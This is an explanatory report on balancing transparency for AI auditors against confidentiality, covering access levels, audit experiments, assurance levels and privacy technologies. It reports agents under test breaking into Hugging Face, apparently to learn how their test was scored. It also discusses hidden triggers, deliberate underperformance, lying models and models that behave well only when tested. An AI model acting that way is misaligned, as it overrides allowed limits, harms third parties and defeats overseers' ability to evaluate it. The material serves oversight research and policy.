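# Reconciling transparency for AI oversight with the confidentiality of models and users

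## What is secret, and what do overseers need to see?

Companies that train advanced AI models keep secret much about how the models work, how they were trained, and what they do in use. Records of that use also contain private information about the people who use the models. Regulators, independent testers and accident investigators want to inspect the same material, since without it they must take a company's word that a model is safe. Other industries have long faced this problem. Inspectors work inside banks, nuclear plants and drug factories, where they see much that a competitor would pay for. The arrangements for AI are still new. Some are technical, such as computer systems that let inspectors get answers from data without receiving the data itself. Others are contracts that require inspectors to keep what they learn confidential, or laws that grant a power to demand information and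 require those who use it to protect what they receive.

A developer is the company that trains and holds a model. An auditor is an outside person or body that tests a model or checks a developer's claims, with or without legal powers. Overseers include auditors, regulators and investigators.

An investigation from the summer of 2026 shows how these interests conflict. In July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices working out what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave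 the three investigators about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from a single week, with the agents' reasoning unedited. They could not query the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. OpenAI could also remove almost any non-public information from the published account. One passage it removed, citing intellectual property, was about how it had trained and used that model.

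Parties other than OpenAI also had something at stake. The agents had posted working Hugging Face credentials on the message board that the investigators read, so the files also contained information that mattered to another company's security. These transcripts came from test runs, but a week of logs from a product in public use would be full of customers' conversations. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, which test writers have to keep from the models that will take it.

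### The secrets and their owners

A developer's most valuable secret is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. The next most valuable secrets are the architecture (the number, size and arrangement of the model's layers) and the training methods, including how the developer chose, filtered and generated its data. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a detailed account of the datasets could let competitors copy the methods used to build them.

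Raw reasoning traces also belong on the list, because many models write out their working before they answer, and a competitor can train its own model on that working. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes developers' concern that a service may give away intellectual property by returning reasoning traces or the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word. Auditors want the same traces because they can show whether a model failed a dangerous task because it could not do it or because it declined to.

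Conversations and business data belong to users, and the developer only holds them. The developer's consent to an audit does not show that a patient or a law firm would agree to let a stranger read the log. The problem also arises in audits meant to benefit users. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, gives the example of a test for discrimination in loan recommendations, which might need personal data about the applicants.

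Auditors, like developers, have reasons to keep some things secret, chiefly their unpublished test questions. If these questions get into a model's training data, the model can score well because it has already seen them. Some questions, such as those about pathogens or cyberattacks, are also hazardous in themselves. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much transparency as possible by default. According to a summary by UK AISI, Britain's government institute for AI security, it makes an exception for hazardous datasets and methods of getting past safeguards.

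Another kind of secret is the details of defences, such as the threshold at which a safety filter blocks a request or a phrasing that gets past it. Nearly everyone is worse off if attackers learn these details, but that does not justify hiding flaws permanently. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws on experience in computer security to reject "security through obscurity" for AI, and favours coordinated disclosure of flaws. Keeping a flaw quiet while someone repairs it is consistent with that advice, as long as the people who could repair it or check the repair are told.

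### What overseers need, and the kinds of access

The material overseers need depends on what they are trying to learn. They may want to measure how a model behaves, examine what happens inside it, check the developer's claims about training and safeguards, or reconstruct an incident.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) set out terms for kinds of access that later work has adopted. Black-box access means only being able to send a model inputs and see its outputs. White-box access means being able to examine or alter the model's internals, such as its weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes when processing an input. Grey-box access gives a limited view of those internals. Documentary access, which the paper calls "outside-the-box", covers the material around the model: code, training data, deployment records and the developer's own test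 results. The table follows Charnock and colleagues' account of what each level offers and what it puts at risk.

| Access | What the auditor can do or read | What it helps to find | What it may expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs, sometimes with raw reasoning or with safety filters off | Dangerous abilities and ways past safeguards | Least of the four, though answers alone can teach a rival's model |
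| Grey-box | See some internal signals, such as word probabilities; train the model further on the auditor's own data | Hidden harmful behaviour; more exact estimates of ability | The model's size and parts of its architecture |
| White-box | See and change activations and other internals | Abilities and faults that questioning alone misses | Internal parameters, in the worst case weights |
| Documentary | Read training-data breakdowns, internal test reports, details of safeguards | Blind spots in the developer's tests; claims that the evidence does not support | Data methods useful to competitors; weaknesses useful to attackers |

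Auditors can measure much of a model's behaviour with black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this access as the necessary minimum because it yields concrete evidence about the system under audit. But auditors can't try every input, and a model with a hidden trigger may behave perfectly until someone happens on the trigger. Access to internals lets them look for the trigger, or for signs of deception, without having to guess which input would reveal the problem.

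Questions about the developer's conduct are harder to answer from outside. If a developer says it removed certain biological material from its training data, a model that answers biology questions badly is consistent with that claim, but so is a model trained to underperform on them. The auditor needs documents, or at least a statement that someone can be held to. Charnock and colleagues cite a very limited form of documentary access. OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The attestation revealed almost nothing, and METR had to take it on trust.

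Incident investigators need the most material because they don't know in advance which part will matter. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR argued after the attack that outside experts should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Logs record what an agent did, but investigators have to experiment to find out whether it would do the same again or what in its training led it to do so.

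### What makes information a trade secret

Developers usually defend their own material as trade secrets. The United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) sets two conditions for a trade secret. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) uses nearly the same test. Model weights easily meet it, and a training recipe or a list of failed experiments can too, but a company's wish to hide an embarrassing fact is not enough to make that fact a trade secret.

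A trade secret gives weaker protection than a patent, which holds even against someone who invents the same thing independently. The owner of a trade secret has no claim against a rival who works it out alone or by taking apart a product the rival lawfully owns. The right also ends once the secret is generally known, which partly explains why developers' lawyers worry about careless disclosure.

A company can disclose a trade secret to an auditor without losing it if the auditor has a duty to keep it confidential. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), a case about safety data that the chemical company Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency to register pesticides, the US Supreme Court said that owners lose their right to a trade secret when they reveal it to people who have no such duty. Under §1839, a recipient who breaks the duty commits misappropriation, for which the owner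 can sue. A non-disclosure agreement creates the duty by contract. In a lawsuit, a judge can create it with a protective order, which *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) lists among the tools for opening up automated systems without giving up trade secrecy.

What the government may do with a company's secrets depends heavily on what it promised before receiving them. The court divided Monsanto's data by the date it was submitted. Before October 1972, the agency had made no promise, so Monsanto could not reasonably expect confidentiality. Between then and September 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for data that both sides accepted as trade secrets. Breaking that guarantee could amount to taking the company's property, which the Constitution forbids without compensation. From October 1978, the law openly allowed the agency to release much of the health and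 safety data, so a company that knowingly submitted its files on those terms, in return for permission to sell, had little ground for complaint. This reasoning suggests that an AI regulator should set its confidentiality terms before companies submit their files.

Trade secrecy does not rule out inspection either. *Subject matter and scope*, the opening chapter of the EU directive, leaves in force any rule that requires companies to disclose trade secrets to authorities or the public for reasons of public interest. World trade law takes a similar approach to medicines and farm chemicals. The treaty text in Open Casebook's *Legal framework* requires governments that demand undisclosed test data to protect it from unfair commercial use. They must also keep it secret, except where disclosure is necessary to protect the public.

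If a developer publishes a safety report, journalists, academics and rival companies can all look for flaws in it, but the developer has to leave out whatever would help a thief. An overseer bound to secrecy can see the omitted parts, but the public then has to rely on that overseer's competence and honesty. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls the underlying problem the transparency-security trade-off, a term from arms control. An army that opens its bases to prove it is keeping a treaty also shows a potential enemy where those bases are weak.

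### How access itself leaks

A duty of confidence covers what an overseer is told, but does less to protect what anyone can learn by using a model. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces research on this to 2016, when computer scientists rebuilt simple models from a moderate number of queries. By 2024, others had recovered part of the weights of commercial language models with carefully designed queries.

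Training text can be extracted the same way. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening of a well-known book, asked them to continue, and kept asking. One model reproduced nearly the whole of a novel almost word for word. Another stopped after the first chapter, and most attempts on the eleven copyrighted books tested recovered a tenth of the text or less. Books are convenient to test because anyone can check the result, but the same method might also extract private documents that a model had memorised.

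The leak that worries developers most is distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Some of the prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Hiding the traces may not help much. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that simple attacks using data easily obtained from current services improved a copying model's reasoning as much as more sophisticated attacks that extract the hidden traces in full. (The condition is that the attacker goes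 on training the copy by reinforcement learning, that is, by rewarding good results.)

These findings show that even black-box access to an unreleased model has some value to a competitor. But they also weaken the case for refusing such access to a vetted auditor, at least once the model is on sale, because the developer already gives much the same access to every paying customer. A developer's caution makes most sense for the smaller set of things that an auditor sees and a customer does not: the unfiltered version, the raw reasoning, and the model months before release.

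### Wide access or tight limits

People who want wide access argue from the harm a missed danger could cause. If an auditor with shallow access wrongly reports that a model cannot help build a weapon, the developer releases it as safe. One commenter told NTIA that auditors should be able to simulate an attacker who had stolen the model, since a real thief would not be limited to the chat window. A developer that decides which logs to hand over and which model to make available also influences the auditor's conclusion, even if it does not intend to mislead. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the only external investigation of the Hugging Face attack was limited to seven questions agreed in advance.

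One reason to limit access tightly is that some losses are permanent. A court can award damages for stolen weights, but it cannot get them back from a foreign government or take them off the internet. Each additional person with access is another person who could be hacked or bribed. Even an honest auditor who reviews several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading developers belong to, argues in *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that assessors should receive only the minimum information necessary, and should prove they can protect it before they get it. Its members have an obvious interest in that rule, but most users would want the same rule for their own conversations. More access also does not always improve an audit much, since Goyal and colleagues found diminishing returns in some of their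 experiments.

Critics reply that "minimum necessary" lets the developer decide what is necessary, and that secrecy also protects companies from criticism. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that nobody can tell whether software qualifies as a trade secret without examining it, and that examining it could endanger the secret. Companies therefore assert secrecy, and outsiders cannot check the claim. Companies also have a motive for secrecy. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists among developers' likely worries that auditors working inside the company will uncover improprieties that bring reputational or legal trouble.

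Confidential disclosure offers a way out of the paradox, because an auditor bound to secrecy can read the material and judge whether it deserves protection. This only helps if the auditor is free to say when material does not deserve it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared internal models and non-public information with METR for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR acknowledged in the report that it depends on good relations with the companies and that this affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that the developer may remove sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and that the auditor should tell readers whether a deletion affects the conclusions.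 Wijk and colleagues put such a statement at the top of their report on the Hugging Face attack, saying that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

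## How much access does an audit need?

Until a few years ago, outside testers of the leading language models worked almost entirely with black-box access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that a serious audit needs more. In experiments since then, seeing inside a model has helped a great deal with some audit tasks and hardly at all with others. Some questions also depend more on the developer's records than on the model.

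### The case for looking inside

An auditor with black-box access can prove that a fault exists by finding an input that triggers it, but can't prove that one is absent without trying every input. Auditors instead pick the inputs they think are relevant, so the results depend on their guesses. A developer that knows the test questions can also adjust the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

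White-box access also lets auditors search with gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. A program can use them to adjust an input step by step until the model fails. Casper and colleagues noted that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, then leading models, came from running such a program on an open model and trying the resulting text on the closed ones. Auditors can also train the model further, which sometimes brings back harmful abilities that safety training had only suppressed.

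The paper's example is a model that may pander to its users' politics. An auditor who can only query the model can pose as a conservative and as a liberal and compare the answers. An auditor who can read activations can also test whether they encode the user's politics at all. If no classifier can tell from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against pandering than any number of sample conversations. Casper and colleagues admitted that such methods were still imperfect.

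Researchers test such claims with auditing games, in which they train a model to have a hidden fault and ask auditors to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025. As Goyal and colleagues summarise it, a team with the weights and the training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, but a team that could only send queries did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show how much the weights alone contributed.

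In a larger experiment, by contrast, a black-box tool worked best. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, it named the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied snippets of text, which the model under audit continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered activations helped with some models but did worse overall. One that pushed the activations towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%.

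This is weaker evidence against white-box access than it looks. The agent ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and worked without the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often failed to use the evidence a tool had turned up. The winning tool also needed raw text completion, which a chat window does not offer, so the developer would still have to give auditors access that most customers lack. The results also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in over 80% of runs on models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but helped much less on models trained on examples of it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether gains measured on planted faults carry over to faults that arise naturally.

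### What more queries can buy

If the auditor wants to know how often something happens, the number of queries matters most. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice once in every 1,000 queries, at random and independently. The chance that *n* queries all show nothing wrong is 0.999ⁿ, so the auditor needs about 3,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. In general, that chance requires about three divided by the failure rate. A failure that occurs once in a million queries would take about three million, though a service with ten million conversations a day would produce it about ten times daily.

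Knowing the model's internals does not change this calculation as long as the auditor draws queries at random and waits for a failure. Internals help when they allow a better method, such as using gradients to direct the search. Charnock and colleagues point out that an auditor who sees the probabilities a model gives to its possible next words can measure performance with fewer samples, by reading those probabilities directly instead of counting outcomes.

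After 3,000 queries without a failure, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. But this holds only if the queries resemble real use, the auditor would recognise a failure, and the model behaves the same way under test as in deployment. Casper and colleagues noted more generally that no finite number of queries guarantees anything about a black box without further assumptions.

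More queries do not help with questions for which those assumptions fail. If none of the auditor's queries contains the phrase that sets off a hidden trigger, the audit will miss the trigger whether it uses three thousand queries or three million. A model that can recognise a test may behave well throughout it. Queries also can't reveal whether the developer left unfavourable results out of its report or has another model it has not mentioned.

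### Measuring the trade between access, queries and computing power

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues set out to measure how far one resource can substitute for another. They used a probe instead of a human auditor. The probe is a small neural network trained for a single audit task. It receives what a given level of access would reveal about the audited model and returns a verdict.

The team varied three resources: access to the model, the number of queries, and compute, measured as the number of parameters in the probe. Access began with the output alone, then added the raw scores or word probabilities behind it, and then the activations of the hidden layers (those between input and output), one at a time, working back towards the input. The team trained probes 64 times for every combination of the three resources and drew contour lines through the combinations that performed equally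 well. Where a line slopes, an auditor can make up for less of one resource with more of another, but where it runs parallel to a resource's axis, more of that resource brings no improvement.

**Fairness gaps.** In the simplest task, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The team trained 1,650 small classifiers (models that answer yes or no) on artificial data and deliberately made some fairer than others. The probe received between 4 and 100 answers from each. More queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. A larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points. Deeper access cut it by only 1 to 3 points, as one would expect, because the gap can be calculated from the model's outputs alone.

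**Manipulated answers.** Another task simulated a developer that cheats by answering a query with the model's response to a different input. A lender could do this by reporting the decision for a similar applicant whom the model treated better. Using 1,500 small classifiers, the team picked substitute inputs that resembled the original but received the opposite answer with about the same confidence. They scored the probes by the chance that a probe rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

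With only the yes-or-no answers, the detection score stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the probe's size or number of queries. Access to the raw score behind the answer added 0.08 on average, and the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it keeps traces of the input that later layers lose. More queries helped up to about 100 per model. Together, the gains bring the detection score to roughly 0.69, so full access still left much of the cheating undetected on average, though that average includes probes with very few queries. The result also depends on the cheat's skill. When the team did not match the substitutes for confidence, the raw score alone was enough to detect the manipulation almost every time.

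**Lies.** The last task used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model was instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and judged whether simple statements were true, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and got wrong a statement that it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

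Access to hidden layers affected probe scores more than the number of transcripts or the size of the probe did, but most of the gain came from a single layer. The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the score on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Without hidden layers, probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts. With one hidden layer, they scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Full access added 0.21 on Mistral's model but only 0.08 on Google's Gemma, because probes that used only the reply's text already scored 0.91 on Gemma, compared with 0.78 on Mistral's model. An access rule based on tests of Gemma would therefore give an auditor of Mistral's model too little access.

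The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not trained on. With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one set of examples, the model changes its answer to a multiple-choice question when the user states a harmful purpose. With full access, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing on these lies, and with word probabilities alone they did slightly better. More training data also lowered the scores of probes that read hidden layers, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average. Goyal and colleagues suspect that those probes had learned details peculiar to the training lies, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive, which would be absent if a model lied without being told to.

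### When one resource can replace another

Goyal and colleagues conclude that developers and auditors can negotiate over access. A developer that will not show its model's internals could offer more queries or computing power instead, and rules could specify the combination of access and resources for each type of audit. Their results support this for some tasks. Fairness auditors lose little by working without the internals, and with Mistral, enough extra transcripts made up for the missing hidden layers. But on average across the four language models, 3,000 transcripts did not replace a single hidden layer, and no number of queries exposed manipulation when auditors saw only yes-or-no answers.

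Charnock and colleagues are more doubtful about such trades. They write that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable", because some faults, such as hidden triggers, stay very hard to find from outside even with the full training data. They accept that deeper access can partly make up for a short schedule. Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups have different kinds of audit in mind. Goyal and colleagues measured how well a probe recognises a fault that has already been defined and labelled. Charnock and colleagues are also concerned with faults that nobody has described yet, so there are no labelled examples for training a probe.

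Simulated audits have other limits too. A researcher needs every level of access and the right answers to draw the contour lines, and a real auditor usually has neither. Two of the tasks used tiny classifiers with five input numbers each. The probes used fixed sets of queries, so they couldn't follow up a suspicious answer as a human investigator would. Counting the probe's parameters leaves out the computation needed to run the model under audit, which can be large when an AI agent works on a task for hours. A better-designed probe might do more with the same resources, so the scores are minimums.

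The experiments also went no further than reading activations. They did not test further training of the model or access to its training data or the developer's internal documents. The finding of diminishing returns therefore applies to seeing more layers, and a developer cannot fairly cite it as a reason to refuse those other kinds of access.

### Two scales of access

Two papers from January 2026 tried to turn the general argument into terms that could be written into a contract or used by a regulator. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed. Evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, whereas under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is considered appropriate for most evaluations. Developers who sign the code are also asked to give outside evaluators "appropriate"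 access, but the code doesn't define exactly what that means.

To fill the gap, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels. Level 1 gives evaluators black-box access, including to the model's raw reasoning and a version without safety training, and basic information such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). They considered it suitable for minor updates and low-risk models. Level 2, for models markedly more capable than their predecessors, also lets evaluators see word probabilities, train the model further on their own data and read a detailed account of the developer's tests. Level 3 adds activations and gradients, a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports, and needs more than 20 working days. They thought developers could already provide Level 2 with little security risk, but they knew of no outside evaluator who had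 tried the white-box access in Level 3 on a closed model. They matched the levels to the code's wording using their own interpretation of it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* instead starts from how much confidence the audit should give. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with cost estimates that its authors call very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor gets | Rough cost | What the audit can still miss |
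|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Black-box access with raw reasoning and word probabilities, some documents; weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Deliberate concealment; abilities that are hard to draw out |
| AAL-2 | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, decision records, staff interviews; months | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs; problems outside the samples |
| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models, training data, authority to examine any decision; several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
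| AAL-4 | Continuous checks down to the hardware, short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It described AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible. Several of its authors work for organisations that test models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would benefit from wider access. But the table shows how little assurance an AAL-1 audit can provide, since the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust.

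*Frontier AI Auditing* borrows its approach to confidentiality from company mergers, where a "clean team" may read a rival's secrets but takes no part in decisions that those secrets could influence. AI auditors could likewise split the work so that nobody sees everything, use monitored devices or work at the developer's offices, and face professional sanctions for leaks. An AI system could analyse material too sensitive to share and pass on a summary. The paper also calls for test environments where the developer cannot watch or influence the auditors' tests. An independent mediator should settle disputes, and if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. Otherwise, a developer could use confidentiality to keep an audit shallow and still receive a clean report.

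### Which questions need deep access

Auditors can measure how often a model fails in ordinary use, or how differently it treats two groups, without seeing its internals. They need enough queries, a realistic sample, and some assurance that the answers come from the model the public uses. They can also learn a lot about dangerous abilities without seeing the internals, provided the developer supplies the model without its safety filters and allows enough time. Being able to train the model further becomes important if it may be hiding an ability, or if customers will be able to retrain it.

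Access to a model's internals is most justified when an auditor has to rule something out, such as a hidden trigger, deliberate underperformance or a substituted answer. Even then, activations provide evidence but not proof, since the probes failed on unfamiliar lies. An auditor who relies on activations should first test the method on faults unlike those used to develop it.

Auditors need records and interviews to answer questions about the developer's conduct, and even full access to the model cannot replace them. An auditor can repeat a sample of the tests to find out whether a company reported only its best results, but needs an account of how the company used its computers to look for an undisclosed model. Incident investigators may need all of this and the model itself.

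Very few of these tasks require the auditor to hold a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor runs analyses on a model's internals while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They warn that some results, such as weights multiplied by activations, could still allow someone to reconstruct the weights. The developer and the auditor therefore have to agree on which analyses may run and which results may leave the servers.

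## What is structured transparency?

Structured transparency is the general name for arrangements in which an outsider gets the answer to a question and learns as little else as possible. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) set out the framework that later work on AI audits builds on. Under its definition, a system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, fixed in advance, about who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with the knowledge. The secret ballot is an ancient example, since everyone learns the result but not how others voted. A sniffer dog at an airport is another, because its handler finds out whether a bag contains explosives without seeing what else is in it.

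Trask and colleagues address only how to enforce such rules, not what the rules should be. They warn that a company could use the same tools to manipulate people with data that no human has looked at.

### What goes wrong when people share information

Once an auditor has a copy of a developer's log, the developer has no technical control over what happens to that copy and can only threaten to sue. Trask and colleagues call this the copy problem, and they think nobody can ever fully solve it.

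Useful facts also come attached to private ones. This is called the bundling problem. A barman who needs to know only that a customer is old enough to drink sees everything else on the driving licence too. The customer can't just cut out the date of birth, because the barman would have no reason to trust a scrap of card. A developer that wants to prove its model refused a dangerous request has much the same problem, since the proof is a user's conversation with the model.

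The usual solution to both problems is a trusted third party, which sees everything and passes on only what matters. But the third party then knows more than anyone else, and someone has to oversee it, which is called the recursive oversight problem. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) adds the edit problem, in which the recipient can't tell whether the holder changed the information before handing it over. For example, a developer could delete the worst conversations from a log, or replace a model after it has passed its audit.

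### The five parts

Trask and colleagues divide the remedy into five parts and explain them by comparison with sending a letter. The last column of the table gives a privacy-enhancing technology suited to each part. These technologies make it possible to compute on data while limiting what anyone learns about it.

| Part | What it guarantees | In a posted letter | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Those who process the information cannot read it | The envelope | Secure multi-party computation |
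| Output privacy | Those who receive the result cannot work back to the inputs | Leaving private matters out of the letter | Differential privacy |
| Input verification | The information comes from the stated source, unaltered | The signature | Digital signatures and commitments |
| Output verification | The agreed computation ran correctly | The wax seal | Zero-knowledge proofs |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the arrangement without the consent of those with a say in it | A safe with a combination lock | Joint approval of each computation |

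Privacy and verification conflict because a regulator who sees less of a log has less reason to believe a statistic drawn from it. Trask and colleagues expect cryptography to reduce this conflict by letting people check facts about data they can't see. The tools overlap, and a working system usually needs several of them.

### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate something from their combined data while each keeps its own data secret. Suppose three developers want to know how many serious incidents they had in total last year, but none will reveal its own number. The true numbers are 12, 7 and 30. Each developer splits its number into three random-looking shares that add up to it on a counter that returns to 0 after 99. The first splits 12 into 45, 81 and 86, which add up to 212, which shows as 12 on the counter. The second splits 7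 into 60, 22 and 25, and the third splits 30 into 91, 14 and 25.

Each developer keeps one share and sends one to each of the others. All three then add up the shares they hold and announce the sums, which are 96, 17 and 36. These add up to 149, which shows as 49, the true total. Any single share is just a random number, so nobody learns another developer's figure from the shares they receive. (Two developers who conspire can still subtract their own numbers from the total and find the third. That is a leak through the output, which input privacy does nothing to prevent.)

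Adding hidden numbers takes little work, but multiplying two of them usually requires the parties to exchange messages. A large language model performs billions of multiplications for each word it generates. Trask and colleagues compare the method with homomorphic encryption, in which one computer calculates directly on encrypted data. Homomorphic encryption needs fewer messages but far more computation. A secure enclave, a hardware-protected part of a computer that the computer's operator cannot read, is much faster than either, but its users must trust the chip.

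None of these methods checks whether the inputs are true. If the first developer enters 2 instead of 12, the protocol still runs correctly, but the total is wrong.

### Differential privacy

Even a correct total can reveal private information about one person. An auditor might ask how many users discussed a certain illness with a chatbot, then ask for the same count without one named user. If the second count is one lower, she knows that user discussed the illness.

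Differential privacy prevents this by adding measured random noise to each answer. The guarantee compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. A method M satisfies it with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for every set of possible answers S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

With ε = 1, including or leaving out one person's data changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. A smaller ε gives more privacy.

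For a simple count, one person can change the true answer by at most 1. The standard method adds noise drawn from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls away on both sides. The chance that the noise exceeds *t* in either direction is e^(−εt), which equals 5% when *t* = ln 20 / ε, or about 3/ε. A count released with ε = 1 is therefore within about 3 of the truth 95% of the time.

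Privacy losses add up over repeated questions, so the data's owner sets a total limit, called the privacy budget. If 100 counts share a budget of 1 equally, each gets ε = 0.01 and its margin of error grows to about 300. An error of that size makes little difference to an auditor counting millions of conversations, but an auditor looking for a problem that affected 40 people couldn't detect it. With more refined accounting, the noise grows only roughly with the square root of the number of questions, but there is a small chance that the privacy guarantee fails.

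A privacy guarantee is also weaker if it covers each row of data rather than each person. According to OpenDP, a project that builds software for differential privacy, LinkedIn let researchers query about 70 million rows in this way, with budgets that its own data managers set. Each row recorded the top post in one user's feed during one session, so a frequent user could account for many rows. If one user can fill up to 50 rows, protecting that user instead of a single row at ε = 1 widens the margin on a count from 3 to 150.

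Differential privacy protects individuals in the data, but it doesn't protect a trade secret that is itself a total or an average, such as the share of computer code in a model's training data. It also makes it hard for an investigator to find one particular case, because it is designed to hide single cases.

### Signatures and commitments

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The developer computes a short signature from a file with its private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. Changing one character in the file makes the check fail.

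A cryptographic commitment lets a developer lock in a file's contents without revealing them. The developer runs the model's weights and a secret random number through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint, and then publishes the fingerprint. Nobody can work out the weights from the fingerprint or feasibly find a different file that produces the same one. When an auditor tests a model months later, the developer can prove that it is the one they committed to. Developers can also commit to a file in many small pieces, then later reveal one piece and prove that it belongs to the file.

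This deals with the edit problem only after the developer commits to a log. If the developer commits on Monday, the log will be the same on Friday, but the developer may have deleted the worst entries the Sunday before. Signatures from someone with less at stake help more. For example, a cloud company that rents chips to the developer could sign its own record of how much computing the developer used.

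### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes the use of these proofs to certify models. The developer keeps the model secret and proves that it reaches a certain level of accuracy or fairness on public test data.

In many such systems, the developer translates the computation into a long list of equations. It then encodes the numbers involved so that a single false number would cause errors throughout the encoding. The verifier checks a few randomly chosen places, which is enough to detect cheating with near certainty. The developer also mixes in random values so that the places checked reveal nothing.

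ZkAudit, the system in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), applies this to a whole audit:

1. The developer publishes commitments to its training data and weights.
2. It proves that it trained the model honestly on those data, using an architecture that it makes public.
3. The auditor sends a program to run on the data and weights, such as a search for copyrighted works.
4. The developer returns the result, with a proof that it came from that program and from the data and weights in the commitments.

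The auditor sees neither the data nor the weights, but step 2 reveals the architecture. The models were also small. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) lists the image classifier MobileNet v2 and a recommendation model among those ZkAudit supports.

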